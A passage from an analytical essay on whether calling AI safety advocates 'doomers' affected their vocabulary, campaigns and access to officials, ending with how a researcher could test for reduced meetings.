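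Any less visible effects of the label would be easiest to find in changes of vocabulary. The Center for AI Policy relabeled its licensing bill as testing requirements, and effective altruists became reluctant to use their movement's name. Both changes would make sense for people tired of being called doomers. But the center was also trying to win over a Republican Congress, and Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud gave effective altruists reason enough to avoid the name.

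Public First's silence about AI in its advertisements is open to the same doubt. Ordinary campaigning is a better explanation than any fear its staff had that talking about catastrophe would make their candidates look like doomers. It also explains why Leading the Future avoided AI, even though nobody was going to call that group's candidates doomers.

Some politicians became bolder. Two days after Trump's posts, Common Dreams quoted Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, saying that the country needed to "pump the brakes" until it had rules, including mandatory safeguards and testing. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligence, according to Curi, and won in a very good year for Democrats. Neither man seems to have been afraid of being called a doomer, but Trump's allies favor the insult, so a Democrat has little to lose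 from it and a Republican who wants testing rules has more reason to be careful.

The safety groups would be hurt most if officials refused to meet them, because they rely largely on private meetings. Transformer describes a movement that has mostly worked behind the scenes and is now divided over whether to seek mass support. Forlini reports a worry that attacks on effective altruism could undo the common ground that was forming on AI rules.

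By the end of September, the label had not stopped work on catastrophic risk in the Senate, where Ted Cruz said he was working with a Democrat on a bill about it. Trump had also invited Dario Amodei to lunch two weeks after attacking him. But a senator and the head of a large company can get a meeting whatever people call them. A small nonprofit with a grant from Dustin Moskovitz may find it harder, and a congressional aide who ignores its emails is unlikely to explain why. Officials' calendars and interviews with former staff could show whether such groups got fewer meetings after the attacks of late 2025. To attribute a drop to the label, a researcher would also have to compare these groups with others that wanted similar rules but had no connection to effective altruism.
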